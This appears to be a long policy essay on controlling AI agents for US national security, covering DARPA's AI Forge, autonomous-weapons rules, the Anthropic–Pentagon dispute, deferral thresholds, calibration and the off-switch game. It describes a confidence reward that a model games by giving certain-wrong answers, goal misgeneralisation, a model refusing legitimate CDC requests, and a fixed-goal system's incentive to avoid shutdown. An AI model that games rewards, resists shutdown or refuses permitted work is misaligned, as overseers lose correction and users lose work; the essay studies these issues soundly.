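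| Challenge | Closest existing work | What national security adds |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for direction | Alignment training | Little, since businesses also want a model that asks when it is unsure |
| Records of origin and change | Proposals for secure hardware that would let outsiders audit a company's systems | Little, although officials need answers about risk before each deployment |
| Sandboxing | Automatic permission checks | Keeping data at different classification levels apart |
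| Runtime correction | Monitoring of internal coding agents | Correction that does not interrupt a fast-moving mission |
| Predictive tests | Sabotage tests and outside attacks on safeguards | Evidence that the agent will perform on a particular mission |

Companies have some commercial reason to work on every challenge in the table, so the case for public money is stronger for particular requirements within each challenge than for the challenge as a whole.

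Another argument for public money is that companies may invest too little in shared tools, even if they invest heavily in protecting themselves. A good test of AI agents helps every buyer compare suppliers, but the company that pays for the test gets only part of the benefit and may find that a rival scores better. DARPA seems to have this in mind when it calls the research "pre-competitive". Companies do sometimes have an incentive to share their tools, though. At ControlConf, Bowen Baker of OpenAI said his team was releasing its tests of how well monitors can read a model's written reasoning, for anyone to use.

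One of the conference's opening speakers raised a possibility that is more awkward for AI Forge: the field may already have plenty of safety techniques, but companies are unwilling to give up capability to use them. If so, another technique from a university would make little difference by itself. A large customer that refused to buy agents without good safeguards might achieve more.

The US government is such a customer. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and that large technology companies were pitching ideas to keep winning federal contracts. So the commercial value of control depends partly on what the government demands. Marge may be right that the market will not solve these problems unprompted, but agencies can change the market through their contracts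 as well as by funding research. Contracts and research funding would work best together, because an agency can only demand a safeguard in a contract if somebody has shown that it is feasible.

The companies that took part in the workshop know better than anyone which problems they are not working on, so their agreement is some evidence for the premise. But they also stand to gain if the public pays for research that makes their models easier to sell to the military. DARPA openly tells companies that AI Forge will help them "expand national security credibility" and draw on university talent.

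### Which needs are specific to government?

According to DARPA, several demands separate national security from commercial AI: life-or-death consequences, actions too fast for traditional human oversight, privacy, old computer systems and strict certification. Most of these also apply in civilian industries. Hospitals make life-or-death decisions and protect private records, banks run on old software, and aircraft makers need certification, so companies that want to sell agents to them have a commercial reason to work on the same problems. The use of force is different because it also raises questions of law and command.

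Agencies that handle classified data need control methods that companies are less likely to develop by themselves. OpenAI can monitor its coding agents because it runs both the agents and the network they work on. If the intelligence office runs a model on a closed, classified network, the developer's staff cannot monitor it. The office has to do that itself, and it may not be free to tell the developer what went wrong. The Action Plan notes that many governments and businesses cannot send sensitive data to the suppliers of closed models, and it supports models that anyone can download. An agency can run these on its own machines, but it then takes on more of the work of controlling them.

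Agents can also leak secrets during ordinary work. An agent might read a secret report about a shipment and then draft an unclassified request for a satellite image of the harbour. The request may reveal which harbour the office is interested in even if it contains no classified phrases, and a filter that looks for such phrases would let it through. DARPA wants sandboxes that control how information flows between classification levels, which is harder than keeping the agent out of a database.

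Old systems cause a more mundane problem. Suppose the office's software for requesting satellite images is twenty years old and accepts any request from a logged-in account. If the agent uses the analyst's account, the software cannot distinguish its requests from hers, and nobody can block the agent's requests without blocking hers too. Banks must have similar difficulties, but an agency may be less able to replace a system that dozens of other units depend on.

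An official who certifies an agent for a mission needs evidence before deployment, whereas the maker of a consumer product can release it, wait for complaints and issue a correction. The official may also need the evidence again after every update. If approval takes six months and the developer releases a new model every three months, the office will always be using an outdated agent or an unapproved one.

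AI Forge is not well placed to study some of these needs directly. Its projects must be fundamental research, which GovSignals lists as the classification level for Pitch Day. A university team working on leaks between classification levels will probably have to invent its own "secret" documents. Its method might work on those but fail on real files, where a harmless detail in one report can become sensitive when an agent combines it with a detail from another. DARPA has left open the possibility of work closer to these needs later. It asked universities whether they could support classified research, and Marge's slides mention security clearances and operationally relevant data. But the first projects are best suited to general methods, which companies also have the most reason to invest in.

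### Other public funders

The US Department of Energy funds AI research on a much larger scale through its Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science. The department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to the University of Florida's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission grant to UF-led team* (2026). The department put the funding at $293 million, or about $1.05 million a project on average if it covers all of them. That is about the size of a Project Venture, but DARPA expects to make only "several" of those awards a year.

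The two programmes have different aims, and their budgets can't be properly compared because DARPA has not published a total for AI Forge. Their subjects overlap, though, with one part of the government paying for autonomous research systems while another is still looking for ways to contain them. The Florida team is building an autonomous AI platform to discover stronger, more heat-resistant materials. In its guide, DARPA names automated scientific discovery as a critical use for sandboxes, in case an "AI scientist" behaves in ways that cause harm.

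Britain's AI Security Institute funds outside researchers through a grant scheme, the Alignment Project, but it also employs its own control researchers. They can follow a problem through several generations of models, whereas a university team in AI Forge has to win a new award to continue after a year.

That difference could matter if AI advances as quickly as some control researchers expect. Several talks at ControlConf used a forecast from the AI Futures Project that gives a one-in-four chance of an automated coder by mid-2028. A full-term Project Venture that began in January 2027 would finish about six months before then, leaving an agency little time to test, certify and deploy the result.

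## Whose direction must a military system follow?

Even if an AI system obeys perfectly, someone has to decide whom it should obey. In the intelligence office, the analyst, the head of her unit and the commander who uses their reports may all want different things from the same agent. Each has authority over only some matters, and the law limits what any of them may order. The company that built the model may also have set conditions on its use. The term "human direction" does not specify which of these people and rules the system must follow, or how closely a person must monitor it.

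### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe a person's involvement by their position in a decision loop. The table matches these positions to the US Department of Defense's categories, broadly following Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

| Position | What the person does | In the analyst's office | Closest Pentagon category |
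|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action before the system takes it | The analyst signs every collection request | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Supervises and can intervene | The agent sends requests, and the analyst can cancel them | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | Neither approves actions nor can intervene in time | The analyst learns of the requests the next day | Autonomous |

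The match is rough because a semi-autonomous weapon can attack a whole group of targets that an operator has selected, such as a formation of tanks, without the operator necessarily approving each shot.

Whether an operator is in the loop or on it depends on orders and circumstances as well as engineering. Anduril, a defence company, makes Altius drones that can carry out an entire mission alone. It has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator made the final decision to attack. A commander could move that operator from in the loop to on it without changing the drone. An enemy can have a similar effect by jamming a radio. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course and pick out targets after losing the signal.

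### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (called the Department of War by the Trump administration since September 2025) first issued in 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let the people who command or operate a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

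The directive also requires engineers to test a weapon realistically, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. The people who authorise or operate it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, the military's own orders about when to use force.

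None of this bans autonomous weapons, which the directive defines as weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated them. A military service that wants one generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. It can skip this review for some defensive weapons, such as those that protect a base or ship from a sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people.

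So the directive does not require a person in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the think tank CSIS shortly before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy. Officials still describe the directive as if it required one. In June 2026 one of them told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may describe current practice. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, but also of no direct statement that it had not. The directive would allow such weapons after senior review.

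The word "appropriate" has no formal definition. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings. The flexibility makes sense for a rule that covers both a ship's missile defences and a long-range drone, but it makes a breach hard to prove. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may now attack the tanks individually, or whether the commander's judgment covered only the formation.

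The directive's scope is also limited. Human Rights Watch (2023), working with a Harvard Law School clinic, noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities and anything that is not a weapon, so it does not cover the analyst's agent, even though the agent's rankings might influence where a weapon strikes.

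On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. The memorandum adds a requirement that AI systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but it sets no minimum level of human involvement in an attack.

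The Pentagon is reorganising for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Congress may also write rules, and a Senate panel has approved some on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The panel's vote does not make them law.

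### How "meaningful human control" differs

Many governments prefer another standard, "meaningful human control". In September 2025, 42 states told the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons that they supported it, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The UN hoped to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but after more than a decade of debate, diplomats still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

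Neither standard has an agreed definition, and they overlap. They differ mainly in when a person has to be involved. A commander can exercise judgment entirely before an attack, by studying the weapon, the area and the likely targets and deciding that the risk is acceptable. The American standard does not require constant control after that. "Control" suggests that someone can still affect the outcome, or has at least limited the targets, area and duration tightly enough to foresee it.

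A drone might search a 50-kilometre square for enemy radar stations over six hours and attack any it finds. A commander who knew the drone well and had good reason to think the area was empty of civilians might meet the American standard. The mission would not satisfy a strict reading of meaningful human control, because nobody checks what the drone has found before it attacks. The limits on area and time might be enough to satisfy a looser reading.

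Some of America's allies use terms from both vocabularies. British doctrine calls for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons, which would bind governments as a Pentagon directive cannot.

The choice of standard affects which control research matters most. If judgment before launch is enough, commanders mainly need tests that predict how a weapon will behave. If they must keep control during the attack, they also need a communications link that survives jamming and enough time to use it.

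### When events move faster than the supervisor

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 fighter in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can change between human and AI control by flipping a switch. DARPA calls this human-on-the-loop testing.

Supervision is rarely as easy as it is here, where one trained pilot watches one agent from inside the aircraft and has every reason to pay attention. But the pilot might need two seconds to notice a mistake and reach the switch, and in that time a fighter flying at 250 metres a second covers half a kilometre. That is probably no great problem at a safe height in a test, but close to the ground or to another aircraft, the pilot could react too late.

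DARPA wants to go further and have pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft in fights beyond visual range. A pilot who checked four aircraft for five seconds each would leave each one unwatched for 15 seconds at a time. The pilot could still choose the mission and the area, but would have little chance of catching a particular mistake. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. The announcement does not include how often pilots took over from the agent, which would help show how much the supervision achieves.

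Cyber defence can leave people even less time. The Army's Project Griffin aims to build agents that read data from network sensors and respond to attacks automatically, because human analysts cannot keep up. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). Earlier in the year, 15 technology companies helped the Pentagon rehearse an attack by thousands of autonomous systems at once. If one analyst took a minute to approve each response, approving 3,000 would take 50 hours.

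The Army therefore wants people to make their decisions before and after the agents act. Administrators would set "confidence thresholds" in advance to determine what the agents may do. A "master kill switch" would stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, an "undo" function would reverse commands, and an audit trail would record everything. This seems a sensible way to use scarce human attention, but the thresholds depend on how accurately the agents estimate their own confidence. The undo function can also restore a lost connection without being able to make up for a warning that failed to arrive while the connection was down.

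Directive 3000.09 does not apply to these agents because they work in cyberspace, so the Army must decide under other rules how much supervision they need. Pugh acknowledged that autonomous agents raise unresolved legal and policy questions.

### Approving without checking

People can supervise badly even when they have plenty of time. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* by having students watch gauges during a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention and what to do. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or gave bad advice.

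When the aid missed an event, the students who relied on it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Many who had the aid also followed its bad advice, even though it contradicted completely reliable gauges. The students were not professional pilots, and the aid was much simpler than a modern AI system, so the exact figures may not apply to military staff.

How much people know about AI seems to affect how far they trust its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. These results give the Pentagon a reason to test its courses before relying on them, but they do not prove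 that a short course makes officers worse supervisors, because the study compared different people rather than training the same people over time.

Suppose the analyst's agent fails to flag ten urgent reports out of a thousand. At the rates in the flight experiment, an analyst working with the agent would miss about four of them. An analyst working alone would probably miss none if she had time to read all thousand reports, but she doesn't. The office should therefore compare the pair's performance with what the analyst or the agent could realistically do alone. It could also plant a few known mistakes among the agent's drafts and count how many the analyst catches. If she signs nearly all of the flawed drafts, she is exercising very little judgment even though she is formally in the loop.

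### The commander, the law and the developer

Commanders usually want to use a system in ways that both the law and the developer's terms allow. The hard cases are those where the developer's terms forbid something a commander wants to do, but the law allows it or does not clearly address it. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with this kind of conflict.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions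 but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use".

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to declare it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from sensitive systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

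The Pentagon bases its case on the chain of command, because commanders answer to elected leaders for their decisions and a software supplier does not. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception. If Anthropic did offer this, it was a poor offer, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's approval. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model in the middle of an operation.

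Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. Two civil liberties groups supported the company in court with a brief on how much data the government collects and the dangers of applying AI to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

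Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance need separate defences. A maker is well placed to judge whether its product can do a job safely, so the reliability argument for the weapons limit is strong, but it will weaken if the models become reliable enough. The surveillance limit depends much more on a view about what governments should be allowed to do. Anthropic has more right to decline surveillance work than to decide for the country whether its government may do it.

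On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in Anthropic's favour. She found that the company could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that it could enforce its limits only through the contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model with opaque workings. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She also noted that Michael had written "we are very close here" to Amodei about a draft contract on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk.

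On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

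Lin's ruling struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans, but the other designation stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

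Katsas's concern has more substance than Michael's. Anthropic cannot switch off a model that runs on the Pentagon's own systems, but training can make a model refuse requests, and the model keeps that tendency wherever it runs. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Officials bound by a contract can argue about what it means, but a trained refusal stops the work immediately, even when the model has misinterpreted the request. The Pentagon already tests each new model before approving it for use, and it could use those tests to check for such refusals, whatever the contract permits.

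OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that became public, Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater." Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic.

The White House has since adopted much of the Pentagon's position as general policy. Its memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets this as an order to drop companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Operators need to know when a system changes,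 but this rule also requires a developer that finds a dangerous fault to get permission before correcting it.

The Pentagon does want developers to take responsibility in other areas. The day before Trump signed the memorandum, Michael said AI companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons, as Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. He was worried about cyber weapons that companies release, not about the military's own use of AI.

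### Could a system be too obedient?

Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but a perfectly obedient system would carry them out as reliably as lawful ones. Large abuses also need the cooperation of many people, such as clerks, guards and pilots, any of whom may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. A leader who replaced them with obedient AI agents would need far fewer people to agree. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies. Progress in control could increase this danger by making AI systems reliable enough to be useful to a would-be dictator.

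The government's reply is to hold people responsible. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The White House memorandum likewise keeps commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties, and it defines the chain of command as authority used "to accomplish a lawful objective". The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's commitments to constitutional rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

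People should answer for what they order, because a military court cannot punish a model. But punishment comes after the harm, and only if someone outside the plan learns of it. If the head of the analyst's unit ordered the agent to search the private messages of political opponents, colleagues might never see the order. The leaders most likely to misuse such a system may also control the officials who would investigate them.

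Another proposal, from *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), is that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when the people they serve tell them to. This would preserve some of the resistance that human staff now provide. But whether an attack is lawful often depends on facts the agent may not know, such as who is inside a building. A mistaken refusal could cost lives, and an enemy might learn how to provoke one. Whoever trains the refusals also gains influence over military operations, which is what the Pentagon objects to.

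An agent could avoid some of these problems by holding a doubtful order and referring it to a military lawyer or a second officer. It would be less obedient to one commander, but the final decision would not pass to a machine or a company. This would work well for the order to search private messages, which can usually wait an hour. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile would not have time for a referral, so lawyers and commanders would have to settle that system's limits before the ship sailed.

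The office could also divide authority without asking the agent to judge the law. It could require approval from outside the unit for any search involving Americans, and send an independent inspector a log that the unit cannot edit. The agent would still obey, but no one could direct it alone. Such arrangements depend on the independence of the people in them, so a leader who could replace the lawyer and the inspector could get past both.

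## Can a model recognise its limits and ask for direction?

An agent can refer doubtful decisions to a person only if it can tell which decisions are doubtful. DARPA calls its challenge on this subject "verifiable steerability". DARPA wants this ability built into the model because it considers guardrails added from outside too brittle. It also wants tests that give officials evidence that the model has the ability.

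Deferral means handing a decision to a person instead of acting alone. Suppose the agent in the intelligence office drafts a request to photograph a harbour, but two harbours in the region have similar names. To defer well, the agent needs a realistic estimate of the chance that it picked the wrong one, and a rule for deciding when that chance is too high. Its training must also have made it more inclined to ask than to proceed.

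### How training produces the wrong goal

DARPA attributes many AI failures to goal misspecification or goal misgeneralisation. Goal misspecification occurs when the training objective does not capture what people want. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the objective is correct, if the system learns a different goal that fits the training examples about as well and pursues that goal when conditions change.

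*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a clear case of misspecification. The researchers wanted a language model to state its confidence accurately. Before training, the model answered about 9% of questions correctly but stated an average confidence of about 60%. Training with a logarithmic reward for accurate confidence reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 51 percentage points to half a point, but the model no longer got any answers right.

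The likely reason is a loophole in the reward, which scored the honesty of the model's stated confidence but not the usefulness of its answers, though the researchers wanted both. A standard logarithmic score gives the model ln(p) for a right answer and ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is its stated confidence. A model that can answer a question correctly 20% of the time and honestly states 20% confidence scores 0.2 × ln(0.2) + 0.8 × ln(0.8), or about −0.5, on average. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, it scores zero, the highest possible score.

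Langosco, Koch and colleagues describe the best-known experiment on misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for getting the coin, so the objective was correct. But in training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

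The CoinRun agent kept its skills in the new situation but pursued the wrong goal. DARPA's guide doesn't distinguish this from a loss of skill when it describes misgeneralisation as a learned capability that "fails catastrophically" in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent which keeps its skills while pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous than one that stops working. It is also less likely to ask for help, because it can know how likely it is to succeed at a task and still be wrong about what the task is. The CoinRun agent, for example, could have been almost certain, correctly, that it would reach the end of the level, without any sign that this was the wrong place to go.

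More varied training helps. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at finding it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the reward over a fairly large area before their agent stopped heading for the corner. Developers also have to know which feature to vary. In another maze, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, though its training had not established whether colour or shape was the goal.

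### When is it worth asking?

Let p be the chance that a draft is wrong, C the cost of acting on a wrong draft, and r the cost of having a person review it. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × C. If it asks, and the reviewer always catches the error, the loss is r. The agent should therefore ask whenever

**p × C > r**

or, equivalently, whenever p is greater than r/C.

Suppose a mistaken request wastes a satellite pass worth $10,000 and a review costs $50 of the analyst's time. The agent should act alone only when its chance of error is at most 50/10,000, or 0.5%, which means being at least 99.5% sure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the same trade-off in automatic recognition systems that can reject a case instead of guessing.

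The rule assumes that review catches every error. If the analyst catches only half of them, a review saves half as much and the threshold doubles to 1%, so the agent should ask less often. If she signs whatever she receives, the agent gains nothing by asking. The threshold can also change during the day. When many reports arrive at once, each minute of the analyst's time is worth more, so the threshold rises just as the work becomes less familiar.

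A good deferral rule can save a great deal of money if the agent can tell its good drafts from its bad ones. Suppose 20 drafts in every 1,000 are wrong:

- If the agent never asks, the errors cost $200,000.
- If it asks about every draft, the reviews cost $50,000.
- If it asks about exactly the 20 wrong ones, they cost $1,000.

An agent that knows only its overall error rate of 2% has to ask about everything, since 2% is above the threshold.

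It is also hard to check whether the agent meets the threshold. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.5% when it acts alone, the office would need about 600 such decisions without a mistake. If the agent estimates its chance of error at 0.3% when the true figure is 3%, it will act alone and lose an average of $300 per decision to save the $50 cost of a review.

### Measuring confidence

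Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the agent states 90% confidence in each of 100 drafts and 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to turn such gaps into a score.

To calculate expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. For each group, they find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result depends partly on where they draw the lines between groups.

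The Brier score avoids that problem. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. A model does best on average by stating its true belief. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% will score 0.1875 on average.

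Good calibration alone does not make an agent able to defer. If it gets 90% of its drafts right and states 90% confidence in every one, its calibration error is zero, but the analyst can't tell which drafts to check. Researchers measure how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) reports scores between 0.68 and 0.83 for its new method on six sets of questions, and between 0.50 and 0.61 for P(True), which asks the model how likely its own answer is to be true. Even the new method would rank many bad drafts as safer than good ones.

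### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any measure of confidence into a list of possible answers with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose the office wants the agent's list to include the right harbour at least 90% of the time. The staff take 99 past reports with known answers and record a score for how implausible the agent rated the right harbour in each. They use the 90th-lowest score as a cutoff. For each new report, the agent lists every harbour that scores no higher than the cutoff, and it asks for direction if the list contains more than one.

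The guarantee depends on how the scores rank. If the new report comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions among them, so it has at least a 90% chance of landing in the first 90. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is a poor measure, but the lists are then longer and the agent asks more questions.

Even when nothing changes, the guarantee covers only the average over all reports. The agent could meet it while succeeding on 95% of reports about familiar harbours and only 40% of reports about unfamiliar ones, if those make up one report in eleven. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases where the agent acts without asking. If half of the lists contain a single name and all of the failures fall in that half, the agent will be wrong in 20% of those cases. For the 0.5% threshold, the staff would need at least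 199 past reports before the method could give a useful cutoff.

When conditions change, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose the office set its cutoff using reports about a land border, and the crisis then moves to a port. The new scores may be much higher than the old ones, so the right answer may usually be missing from the list. The staff cannot detect this from the calculation. They can check recent reports by hand and reset the cutoff, but in a crisis they may not learn the right answers until it is too late.

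A change of language may have a similar effect. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) examines calibration and abstention (declining to answer) in African languages. It cites a 2026 paper on how a single confidence threshold gives "unequal coverage" in different languages. If an office tested its agent mostly on English reports, the same threshold may not suit reports in Hausa.

### How well do current models know their limits?

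Models have improved quickly at declining questions they cannot answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. The test rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining. Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means that a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 44, according to Artificial Analysis.

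Part of this gain comes from knowing more. Claude Fable 5.2 now answers 79% of the questions correctly, up from 67% for Claude Fable 5.1. In the latest results from Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. But a low rate can be misleading by itself. The lowest rate in earlier results was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably achieved it by declining most questions.

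The test also sets a much lower threshold than the office work requires. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. The agent that drafts satellite requests should act alone only when it is more than 99.5% sure. A model could therefore score very well on the test and still ask far too rarely in the office. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) draws the same distinction in open language models, between declining to answer and following the user's stated scoring rule.

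ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested stated confidence directly. They gave 15 frontier models 200 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, spatial reasoning, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

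All of these models are older than the current leaders, and one volunteer is weak evidence of how models compare with people. But the study shows that more accurate or newer models are not necessarily better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of Google's newest models at the time, yet its calibration was worse than the previous generation's. A Brier score combines accuracy with calibration, so an office cannot use it to check whether an agent's stated 0.5% chance of error is accurate. A set of 200 questions is also too small to establish that.

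Published figures can also change with the method of measurement. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's announcement that the company first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% on the day of the model's launch. OpenAI also lowered the previous model's figure from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said the corrections were meant to give the best estimate of the model's performance, but the change in Astra's figure was more than four times the office's 0.5% threshold.

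Models may guess partly because tests have rewarded them for it. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) describes a research paper that classed nine of ten widely used AI tests as giving no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that says it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience removes that incentive, which may be one reason to expect further progress.

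### Why would an agent let a person overrule it?

A system built to achieve a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it usually cannot achieve the goal once off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the goal can instead give a system a reason to let a person switch it off. In the paper's model, an agent can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The agent aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

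Suppose a satellite request is worth +10 to the office if it answers the analyst's question and −20 if it reveals the office's interest without answering it. The agent believes the first outcome has a 60% chance and the second 40%.

- If it acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers to an analyst who always judges correctly, she approves the good requests and rejects the bad ones, so the value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

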